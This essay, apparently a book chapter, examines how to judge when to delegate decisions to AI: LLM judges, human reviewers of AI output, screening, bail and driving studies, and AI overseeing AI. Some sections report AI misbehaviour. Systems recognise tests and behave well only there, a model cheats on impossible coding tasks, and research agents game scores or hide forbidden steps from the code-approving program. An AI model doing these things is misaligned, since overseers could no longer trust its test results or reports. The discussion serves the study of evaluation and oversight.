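A developer whose new model may be better than all earlier ones might ask an older model to mark its answers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this can reverse the true ranking of models. Suppose the judge answers 84% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and two newer models answer all of those and some others correctly, for totals of 90% and 95%. The judge marks an answer right if it matches its own, so it marks a newer model wrong on every question that the newer model gets right and the judge gets wrong. It therefore gives the 90% model a score of 94% and the 95% model a score of 89%.

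The problem also appears with real models, though they are not so neatly ordered. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, to mark ten leading models on a test of general knowledge, and the resulting ranking was badly out of order. They calculate that a judge would generally have to agree with the truth more than 99% of the time to guarantee the right order for models whose scores differ by only a few points.

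Judges also favour models like themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. A judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself (an average correlation of 0.84), and some of this effect remained after they allowed for the marked models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family gave a smaller Qwen model 71% and a Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51% when they answered the questions as multiple choice.

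An evaluator can correct for a judge's bias if she knows whether some of the answers it judged are correct. Suppose the judge passes 90% of a model's answers on a large test. On a small sample that experts have checked thoroughly, it passes 91%, but only 86% are correct. The judge's pass rate on the sample is 5 points too high, so the evaluator lowers her estimate of the model's accuracy from 90% to 85%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly builds the judge's rates of false passes and correct passes into the estimate instead of treating its verdicts as true.

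Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how far such corrections can reduce the number of true answers needed. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it marks, the best unbiased method can at most match the precision of having twice as many true answers. An evaluator with 500 thoroughly checked answers can get the precision of 1,000 at best, even if the judge marks a million more. In the paper's experiments, the gain was usually smaller. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could raise the limit to four times, and the limit may not apply where judging an answer is much easier than producing it. But these corrections need some true answers, so they can't help with questions where nobody has any.

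### From checkable questions to the rest

Finding out which of two delegates is more reliable requires knowing the correct answer to fewer questions than measuring how reliable each one is. When two delegates give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements contribute to the difference between their error rates. If an AI is 95% accurate, a doctor is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they disagree on 140 of every 1,000 cases, and the AI is right in 95 of those. Finding the correct answers for a random sample of about 60 disagreements would usually be enough to show that the AI makes fewer errors.

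A hospital can therefore save its most expensive checks for disagreements. This is the best reply to the objection that nobody can compare decision-makers without first being able to check them, since only a small fraction of cases need a verifier. But the hospital would not learn how often the AI and the doctor are both wrong, so it could not tell whether either is good enough to use.

If nobody can settle even the disagreements, the principal has to infer the sources' reliability from their answers to other questions. Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Who's the Expert?*, give the example of two doctors who disagree about whether a patient has a certain condition. One of them had said that a different patient did not have the condition, but a blood test confirmed that the second patient did. That is a reason to believe the other doctor about the first patient. Their formal model assumes that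 one source is completely reliable, that every source is honest, and that each source's expertise is the same from case to case.

An AI may not be equally reliable on checkable and uncheckable questions. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of checkable questions and a doctor on 90%, but the AI is right on only 70% of uncheckable questions and the doctor on 80%. If 40% of questions are uncheckable, the doctor is more accurate overall, by 86% to 85%, although the AI does better on every test anyone can run. This is a particular worry for systems that learn from marked answers, because their training improves them on the questions people can mark.

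Delayed outcomes can help an evaluator judge whether the AI's lead over the doctor extends to questions that nobody has settled yet. She can compare the two on questions that took a day, a year or ten years to settle. If the AI's lead shrinks from 5 points to 3 to 1 as the delay grows, she has reason to doubt that it leads on unsettled questions. She must also make sure that the AI did not learn the answers to old questions in training.

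Forecasts avoid that problem because nobody knows the outcome when they are made. People and AI systems can forecast the same events, and an evaluator can later score their probabilities against what happened. But such records are of little use for rare disasters. If one forecaster estimates a 1% chance of a certain kind of failure at each opportunity and another estimates 0.1%, it would take about 300 opportunities without a failure to count strongly against the first.

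Evaluators can also plant cases with known answers among the real ones. Suppose they hide 100 flaws in some code, and an AI reviewer finds 90 of them along with 45 flaws the programmers made by accident. If accidental flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the code had about 50 accidental flaws, and the reviewer missed about five. But if the reviewer finds only 45% of accidental flaws, there were 100, and it missed 55. People can only plant flaws they have thought of, so planted flaws may well be easier to find.

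### When the system recognises the test

All of these methods also assume that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone will check its work. If it can tell the difference, a good test record may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose a system would misbehave 3% of the time, but it recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. It will fail only 0.3% of its tests, so it will look ten times safer than it is.

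This can happen without hidden aims, because training that rewards good marks can teach a system to pass the test instead of doing the task. Claude Opus 4.7's attempts to cheat on impossible coding tasks are an example, although they do not show that the model can tell tests from real use.

If a system has hidden aims, the value of its clean record depends on how many of the tests it fails to recognise as tests. In the earlier example, Alice thought there was an 8% chance that Bob was a saboteur. Suppose she now gives him 20 tests, that an honest Bob would pass them all, and that a saboteur would give himself away in any test he didn't recognise.

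| Share of tests a saboteur recognises | Chance that he passes all 20 | Chance that Bob is a saboteur after 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 90% | 12% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 82% | 6.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 8.0% |

The table assumes that a saboteur's chance of recognising each test is independent of the others. But tests often share features, such as invented company names or unusually convenient opportunities to misbehave. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a saboteur has learned to recognise a feature all 20 tests share, and that he fails if he hasn't. Then 20 passes lower Alice's 8% only to 7.3%, and more tests of the same kind would not lower it further.

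The other kinds of evidence have the same weakness. Copies of a system that all recognise a test will agree with one another. A system can also answer consistently, forecast honestly and report every planted flaw only while it expects someone to check. Delayed outcomes from real use are harder to prepare for, but a system might still learn which kinds of real cases people follow up.

Evaluators can respond by making tests resemble real use, for instance by replaying real cases. A system that can't distinguish tests from real use has to treat any real case as a possible test, so its behaviour in tests becomes good evidence again. This is easiest for ordinary work and hardest where the stakes are highest. Evaluators can use a simulated power grid to test whether an AI would misuse control of a real one, but a capable system may detect the simulation, and evaluators can't safely run the test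 on a real grid.

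## What happens when AI replaces, advises or is reviewed by people

A hospital whose software misses fewer cancers than its doctors do may still do best to use both. The options usually include at least people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. A trial comparing doctors with and without the software can show whether it helps them, but not whether it would do better by itself. If a trial tests only the software, it can't show whether a doctor would improve the software's answers or make them worse.

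### When a reviewer improves the answers

People who are uneasy about delegating to an AI often propose having a person review its decisions. A reviewer may catch the AI's errors, but she may also overturn its correct answers. The earlier formula for delegating with a check did not account for correct answers being overturned.

Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $s$ the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and $f$ the share of its right answers that she wrongly overturns. On yes-or-no questions, overturning a wrong answer always gives the right one, so the accuracy after review is

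$$a(1-f) + (1-a)s .$$

This is higher than $a$ only if

$$(1-a)s > af .$$

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and the reviewer catches half of its errors. Out of 1,000 answers, she corrects 25 wrong ones, so her review improves accuracy only if she overturns fewer than 25 of the 950 right ones. This means that $f$, the share of right answers she overturns, must stay below about 2.6%. The limit is 12.5% for an AI that is right 80% of the time and about 0.5% for one that is right 99% of the time. A reviewer who catches half of the errors and overturns 2% of the right answers would raise accuracy from 95% to 95.6% with the first system, but lower it from 99% to 97.5% with the most accurate one. If a hospital buys more accurate software, a review that used to help may therefore start to do harm, even though the reviewer is as good as before.

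One remedy is to send the human reviewer only the cases where the AI states low confidence. If the AI is right on 70% of those, the reviewer can overturn up to 21% of its right answers and still improve overall accuracy on them. But this works only if the AI's stated confidence is lower when it is wrong.

The condition also treats all errors as equally bad. If the errors she catches are ten times as harmful as the ones she introduces, she can introduce ten times as many as she catches before the review does more harm than good.

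### What experiments with human-AI teams have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Judged only on measured performance, using the better of the two alone would have worked better on average than combining them.

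The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One experiment showed both outcomes, using two tasks on which the AI was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. But when classifying pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

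When people reviewed the AI's answers, those judging hotel reviews must have changed at least 5.5% of its right answers to wrong ones, even if they corrected none of its errors. Those classifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own opinion. If so, this is a problem for the comparative argument, because a principal is most tempted to delegate when the AI is better than the human, which is also when a human reviewer is least likely to improve on the AI's answers.

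The same three researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, such as chatbots, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People and AI together again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the studies never measured the AI alone. The review itself relies on AI work that is hard to check. People audited 30 papers at each stage, and the researchers concede that agreement from a second AI model doesn't establish accuracy.

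Both reviews probably overstate the shortfall a little. They compare the combination with whichever candidate scored higher, and when scores contain random error, the higher one is more likely to be too high than too low. A principal also has to choose before she knows which candidate is better. But I doubt that these effects explain a gap of half a standard deviation where the AI was stronger.

How people and AI share the work may matter more than whether they work together. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to draw conclusions from. In the 2026 data, combinations that divided the work did better than those that didn't, but this result was exploratory and the studies also differed in other ways.

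### Relying too much and too little

Researchers call accepting wrong advice *over-reliance* and rejecting correct advice *under-reliance*. A reviewer who over-relies on the AI has a low $s$, and one who under-relies on it has a high $f$. Interventions that reduce one problem often worsen the other. For example, a warning that the AI makes mistakes may lead a reviewer to overturn more of its correct answers as well as more of its wrong ones.

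*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured both kinds of mistake. It classed the interventions' effect as positive in seven studies, negative in five and absent or unclear in six. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so they provide little evidence of how a radiologist would behave.

Experts can work well with AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had 23 expert players compete alongside 16 AI agents in a question-answering game. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. Players missed 3.7% of their opportunities to benefit from correct suggestions and followed misleading ones 1.5% of the time. But they missed 60.7% of these opportunities when an AI suggestion agreed with their own wrong first answer. The models' reported confidence was almost no help in telling who was right when players and AI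 disagreed.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, describes a program that chose between a person's answer and GPT-5-mini's according to how confident each was. The model alone was right on 68.9% of questions, a majority vote of people on 49.9%, and the combination on 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so perfect choices would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The program gained only 0.4 of a possible 8.9 percentage points because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

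The researchers then took the questions on which the model was least sure and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. About two-thirds of the gain came from questions the model got right, where people improved by 17.4 points. They improved by 5.3 points on the questions it got wrong, which could be due to chance. The participants were paid volunteers recruited online, and specialists might have caught more of the model's errors.

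*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by those without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

| Task | People alone | People and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 69% | 73% |
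| Bird pictures (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Mixed questions, program chooses (Xu and colleagues) | 49.9% | 69.3% | 68.9% |
| Written medical cases (Sánchez) | 74% | 76% | 92% |

A written case already contains the relevant facts, which a doctor normally has to get from a patient, so the last row isn't enough to conclude that hospitals should replace their doctors with a chatbot. But the trial does show that giving people access to a better judge doesn't make them as good as the judge. The studies that Sánchez reviews also suggest that doctors often fail to catch an AI's errors. In one experiment, readers of scans became much less accurate when the software's suggestions were wrong, and in another, wrong advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works.

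### Breast screening: the MASAI trial

The best evidence on AI in breast screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure. In the AI-supported group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, roughly a tenth of the total, so the software never cleared a scan by itself. The radiologists saw the score. On scans that scored 8 or more, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, after first looking at the scan without them.

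*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists made 61,248 readings in the group screened with AI and 109,692 in the group screened without it, a reduction of 44%. They found 338 cancers with AI (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 without it (5.0 per 1,000). The share of healthy women called back for more tests was about the same in both groups.

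The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a normal reading, because finding more cancers at screening does not show that fewer are missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did. They could not show that it reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 18%.

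Screening found 80.5% of all cancers in the AI group, compared with 73.8% in the other group. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Some will have been dangerous tumours found early. Others may have been growths that would never have harmed the woman, and finding those leads to treatment she didn't need. If the next screening round finds fewer cancers in the AI group than in the other group, many of the extra ones were probably caught early. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

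MASAI therefore supports replacing most second readings with software. It compared people alone with people using AI, but did not test AI alone, which Katz's plan would use on the scans that the software clears. Nobody can work out from the published results how AI alone would compare with people, because the software never analysed the control group's scans and the radiologists in the other group knew its scores.

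A study closer to his plan appeared in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the software excluded low-risk scans and radiologists read only about a third of the total. They found 15% more cancers, but also called back nearly 15% more women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published up to 2025, had concluded that nobody had yet produced the evidence needed to let AI replace radiologists. One such study adds to the evidence but isn't enough, particularly as the review found that the accuracy of software varied a great deal between settings.

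### What reviewers do to an AI's correct warnings

A British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), tested an AI whose readings were subject to human review. The study used old scans from 45,602 women and replaced the second of the two original readers with software made by Google, where several of the researchers work. When a case needed a final decision, a pair of human readers made it, as they would in a clinic. The researchers already knew which women had developed cancer in roughly the three years after their scans.

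Before this final decision, either the first reader or the software had flagged 65.4% of the women who had or later developed cancer, and 11.8% of the healthy women. Afterwards, 49.2% and 3.2% were still flagged. The pairs removed roughly 3,900 false alarms and 120 correct ones, or about 33 false alarms for each correct one.

That is an excellent result if all errors count equally. Only about 8% of the flagged women had cancer, so the pairs had far more wrong flags to remove than correct ones to remove by mistake. Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a chance of early treatment than to call back a healthy woman.

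The software had correctly flagged 93 of the women whom the pairs of readers cleared. In 80 of these women, the cancer was found only between screenings or at the next round, so the software might have brought the diagnosis forward by months or years. But among the 84 women for whom the researchers knew where the cancer was, the software had marked the wrong place in 36, so the readers had good reason to reject those marks. In 24 others, it had marked only the cancer, and the readers still cleared the woman.

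The arrangement with software found 49.2% of the cancers and the one with two people found 48.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both figures are low because the long follow-up counted cancers that may not have been visible on the original scan. The software saved an estimated 40% of reading time, even though it produced 53% more cases for the pairs to settle. Nearly all of its advantage in spotting future cancers was lost at the final decision. It had helped to flag 32.4% of the interval cancers, but the pairs kept only 8.8%.

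Katz's plan would have radiologists review only the scans that the software flags, where review most easily reduces errors. Reviewing the scans it clears is harder to justify by counting errors, because nearly all of them really are normal. Suppose that six in every 1,000 cleared women have cancer and that a radiologist would catch a fifth of those cancers. To reduce the total number of errors, she would have to recall fewer than about 0.12% of the healthy women, and no radiologist recalls so few. If she recalled 3% of them, she would find 1.2 cancers per 1,000 women and make about 30 needless recalls. Leaving aside her time, the review is therefore worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about 25 times as bad as a needless recall, and many people would say it is. A hospital that dropped this review because software makes fewer errors would be assuming that it isn't, perhaps without noticing.

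### Courts: what would a detained person have done?

A judge who sets bail has to predict whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released. The court can later check this prediction only for defendants it releases, because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done.

This makes it hard to compare a judge with an algorithm. Suppose an algorithm would release a man whom the judge detained. Researchers could estimate how he would have behaved by looking at released defendants with the same age, charge and criminal record. But the judge may have detained him because of something that isn't in the data, such as a threat he made in court, and the estimate would then be unreliable.

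Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied hundreds of thousands of bail decisions made in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would miss a court date, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%. Simulations suggested that using the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut detentions by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates.

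To deal with the missing outcomes, the researchers used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that cases reach judges more or less by chance. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers know how the lenient judges' 90 behaved after release, so they don't need to guess what a detained person would have done. They let the algorithm pick ten of the 90 to detain, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released. The algorithm did better than the strict judges, who had not always detained the next-riskiest defendants.

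The method can test an algorithm that detains people whom lenient judges released, but not one that releases people whom every judge would have detained. The headline figures include both kinds of decision, so they rest partly on assumptions about how detained people would have behaved if released. The researchers checked how far wrong those assumptions would have to be to overturn their results, and thought the gains would survive. Judges might also care about things the algorithm ignored, such as violent crime or racial disparities, but the researchers found that it could improve on the judges there too. The algorithm could not take account of aims that the data didn't record, such as letting a defendant keep a job.

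These were simulations of an algorithm acting alone. In a study in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge instead received a risk score as advice in some cases, chosen at random. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, adds up points for age and criminal history. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025) found that the score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have made them worse.

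Randomly assigning defendants to a judge with or without advice lets researchers compare the number of errors, even though they can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. The judge without advice releases 700, of whom 140 offend, and the judge with advice releases 720, of whom 135 offend. The advised judge wrongly releases five fewer people and correctly releases 585 instead of 560. Because random assignment makes the groups similar, each contains about the same number of people who would not offend if released, so the advised judge also wrongly detains about 25 fewer people. In total, the advised judge makes about 30 fewer errors.

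This method doesn't work for the algorithm alone, because no court has let it decide cases. If it would have released 50 people whom the judge detained in both groups, anywhere from none to all of them might have offended after release. The researchers could therefore calculate only a range for its accuracy, but that was enough to show that the algorithms would have imposed cash bail on too many people who didn't need it.

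The two studies don't contradict each other, because they examined different algorithms, courts and outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues built their algorithm from a large amount of local data, while the Wisconsin score assigns points to a few facts and uses the same points everywhere. If a Wisconsin court had relied on the New York result to justify replacing its judges with the score, it would have made its decisions worse.

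Average accuracy also doesn't show whom the reviewer overrules. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, discusses a study of sentencing in Virginia in which judges used their discretion differently for Black and white defendants with the same risk score. The court system counted how often judges departed from its recommendations, but didn't require them to record their reasons in enough detail for someone else to assess each departure. The pattern emerged only when economists analysed the cases together. A court may therefore need to know $s$ and $f$ separately for each group of defendants.

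### Driverless cars and the choice of human driver

Self-driving car crashes are easier to count than the crimes detained people might have committed if released, because crashes can be observed. Human drivers also use the same streets, so their crash rates can be compared with the cars'. The difficulty is deciding which human drivers to include.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, using 56.7 million miles that the cars drove with nobody at the wheel. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same cities. The cars also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. The researchers work for Waymo, which is a reason for caution, though the Insurance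 Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found a large reduction in crashes. The serious-injury estimate is based on only a few crashes, and the cars haven't yet driven far enough to compare deaths.

A fair comparison of driverless cars with human drivers has to account for where they drive. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and Waymo's cars did most of their early driving in cities. A national average would make the cars look worse than they are, so researchers compare them with people driving on similar roads in the same areas. Human crashes are also reported less completely. American regulators require companies to report even minor crashes of driverless cars, but they estimate that people fail to report about 60% of crashes that only damage property and about a third of those that injure someone. Comparing every driverless-car crash with only the human crashes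 in police records makes the cars look more dangerous than they are. Correcting for unreported crashes makes them look safer, but the result then depends on the estimate of how many went unreported.

The crash rate for the average human driver includes crashes by people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose that a driverless fleet has one injury crash per million miles, that human drivers overall have three, and that sober, attentive people in new cars have 1.5. The fleet has 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver, but only 33% fewer than the careful one. Which comparison matters depends on who would otherwise have driven. For a city as a whole, that may be the average driver, but for a passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and one with a professional driver, it is the professional.

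New cars also assist their drivers, for instance by braking automatically before a collision. A person driving such a car is already a combination of human and AI, and this combination is the strongest alternative to a driverless car. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. The driverless cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The driverless cars' advantage was almost as large against these drivers, which is much better evidence than a large advantage over the average driver alone.

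### Überlingen: two advisers and no rule

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger plane and a DHL cargo plane were flying at the same height towards the same point above Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was working at two screens while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of his warning system and his main telephone lines. Less than a minute before the planes were due to meet, he saw the danger and told the passenger plane to descend.

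Both planes also carried TCAS, an automatic system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and chooses opposite manoeuvres for the two crews. Seconds after the controller spoke, TCAS directed the passenger plane to climb and the cargo plane to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller's instruction to descend, while the cargo crew followed TCAS. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

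Either adviser alone would probably have prevented the crash. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one plane would have climbed while the other descended. Without TCAS, the cargo plane would have stayed level and the passenger plane would have passed about 1,000 feet below it. The controller didn't know what TCAS had advised, and TCAS had no information about his instructions. According to the German accident investigators, the international rules at the time were incomplete and partly contradictory about which to obey. A similar conflict had nearly made two Japanese airliners collide the year before.

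In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller says the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must stop trying to change that plane's course until the danger has passed.

The rule makes sense even though TCAS can't do air traffic control, because in the last seconds before a collision it has more recent information about the two planes than the controller's radar gives him, and it can coordinate both crews. That coordination fails if either crew disobeys, so a pilot who overrules TCAS because she thinks it is wrong may cause a crash, even if her own plan would have been safe had the other plane flown level. The reviewer condition assumes that each answer is right or wrong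 by itself, but here whether a manoeuvre is right depends on what the other crew does.

Engineers also changed TCAS after the accident so that it is better at reversing its instructions when one of the planes moves the wrong way. Requiring people to obey a machine is safer if the machine can adjust its instructions when some of them don't follow them.

### Where the evidence supports delegating

TCAS tells pilots only to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, and only when a collision may be seconds away. An autonomous program for detecting diabetic eye disease is similarly limited. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which it found 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, with no specialist checking its readings at the clinic. People really did delegate decisions to both systems, and in each case the possible decisions were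 few enough for people to test in advance.

MASAI and the Waymo studies also compared the AI with what people would otherwise have had: reading by two radiologists for the Swedish women, and a human driver on the same streets for Waymo's passengers. The researchers took outcomes from cancer records, insurance claims and crash reports, so they didn't need a better radiologist or driver to judge the results. In Wisconsin, a similar comparison went against the AI, so the court had reason not to delegate.

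Each study's results support only the arrangement it tested. MASAI supports a procedure in which a radiologist looks at every scan, and the Waymo results apply to cars driving in areas where the company had chosen to operate. Having no person read the scans would remove a safeguard, and sending the cars onto streets they have never driven would change the AI's task. In either case, the measured error rates can't be assumed to hold without further testing.

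## Handing the oversight of AI to AI

Hospitals can learn from the cancers they miss, but a developer that uses AI systems to judge whether the next one is safe may discover a mistake only after release, when nobody could undo the harm. Errors can also build up, because each system helps to design, train and judge its successors. If a trustworthy system has a 95% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, and an untrustworthy one never does, then after ten generations a line that began with a trustworthy system has about a 60% chance of still being trustworthy. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* compares this to a game of telephone, in which "check your work carefully" could turn into "make your work look carefully checked". Once the systems are better at this work than any human expert, no human will be able to judge them better than they judge one another.

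### A researcher trusted more than ourselves

People who favour handing oversight to AI usually cite a shortage of labour. In 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led a team at OpenAI that planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike said he wanted AI to take over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because researchers could then produce up to a thousand times as much. That estimate leaves out the time researchers would spend checking the AI's work. If people still do 1% of the work themselves, and checking the rest takes a twentieth as long as doing it, output rises about 17-fold instead of 100-fold, which gives anyone who wants the full gain a strong reason to stop checking.

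Leike expected checking to be manageable, telling 80,000 Hours that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. By January 2026 he was leading alignment research at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves and only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and "that we trust more than ourselves to do this research well". He thinks researchers will be able to follow what a human-level system is doing because it will be working in their own field.

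On the comparative account of trust, this is a clear and fairly modest standard, but it is hard to apply because researchers would have to compare the model with themselves on work that neither can grade. Leike admits that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success and which he says include alignment research. He would make as much of the research as possible measurable, and compensate for poor judgement with quantity by letting models try many ideas and then repeating the most interesting experiments many times. Repeating an experiment exposes flukes, but a badly designed experiment gives the same misleading result every time. One reader replied that researchers use judgement throughout their work, even in choosing what to plot, so nobody can isolate that judgement and check it.

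Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), calls Leike's goal an "alignment MVP" ("minimum viable product"), meaning AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, argues that building an MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence without an MVP, they could also do it with one, and an MVP might let them succeed even if they couldn't otherwise. That is a good reason to aim for an MVP, but people could build one and be unable to tell that they had.

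An MVP also doesn't require what Carlsmith calls *hand-off*, the point at which people no longer contribute to the safety or quality of the research. They could still read the work as it appears and step in when they see a problem.

Carlsmith thinks the plan could fail in three ways. People may be unable to evaluate the research, the AI systems may scheme, or developers may not provide enough time, data, staff and computing power. He is most hopeful about research that aims to raise a number, such as a test score, and fairly hopeful about ordinary science, where experiments and proofs expose errors. He worries more about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it, as in philosophy. Even with AI help, people might not be able to evaluate it well enough. He doubts, for example, that such help would let ordinary online workers evaluate new string theory research.

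He therefore proposes to automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of evaluating the rest. A commenter on the essay doubts that this can remove a basic asymmetry between making AI more capable and aligning it. Developers can ultimately measure capabilities by objective results such as revenue, but they have to rely on fallible human judgement to assess alignment. They may also be unable to recover from a failed attempt to align AI, as they could from a failed attempt to make it more capable.

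### Research with a score and research without one

The best results so far come from research in which a score measures progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix in small language models. The faults included deception, flattery of users and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and checked its score. The rules barred agents from using test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.

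For each of three to five tests, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 64% of the gap on one test and 25% on another scores 40%, and a method that makes no progress on one of its tests scores zero.

For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues paid 28 alignment researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents found a better method for each, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

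The comparison favoured the agents in two ways. The people could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. If 150 methods are equally good and random error has a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest.

They also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated the format of a test or hid a forbidden step from the program that approved their code. None of these became a winning method. But Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed suspected cheating, so its own blind spots could have hidden some cases, and the true rate may be higher than 2.4%.

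Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research tasks that had no built-in score. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing credits for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. One paper received 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

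The agents did all the engineering without help, but their research was poor. They tested ideas on small or invented datasets, presented weak negative results as findings, and left more than half of the model budget unspent. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that.

AI reviewers had noticed many of the faults that the authors later found. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, yet the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This gives some support to Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation. But a developer that wants AI systems to correct themselves needs them to fix faults as well as spot them. It also needs reviewers that can recognise good work, and these reviews gave no evidence of that ability because they never recommended acceptance.

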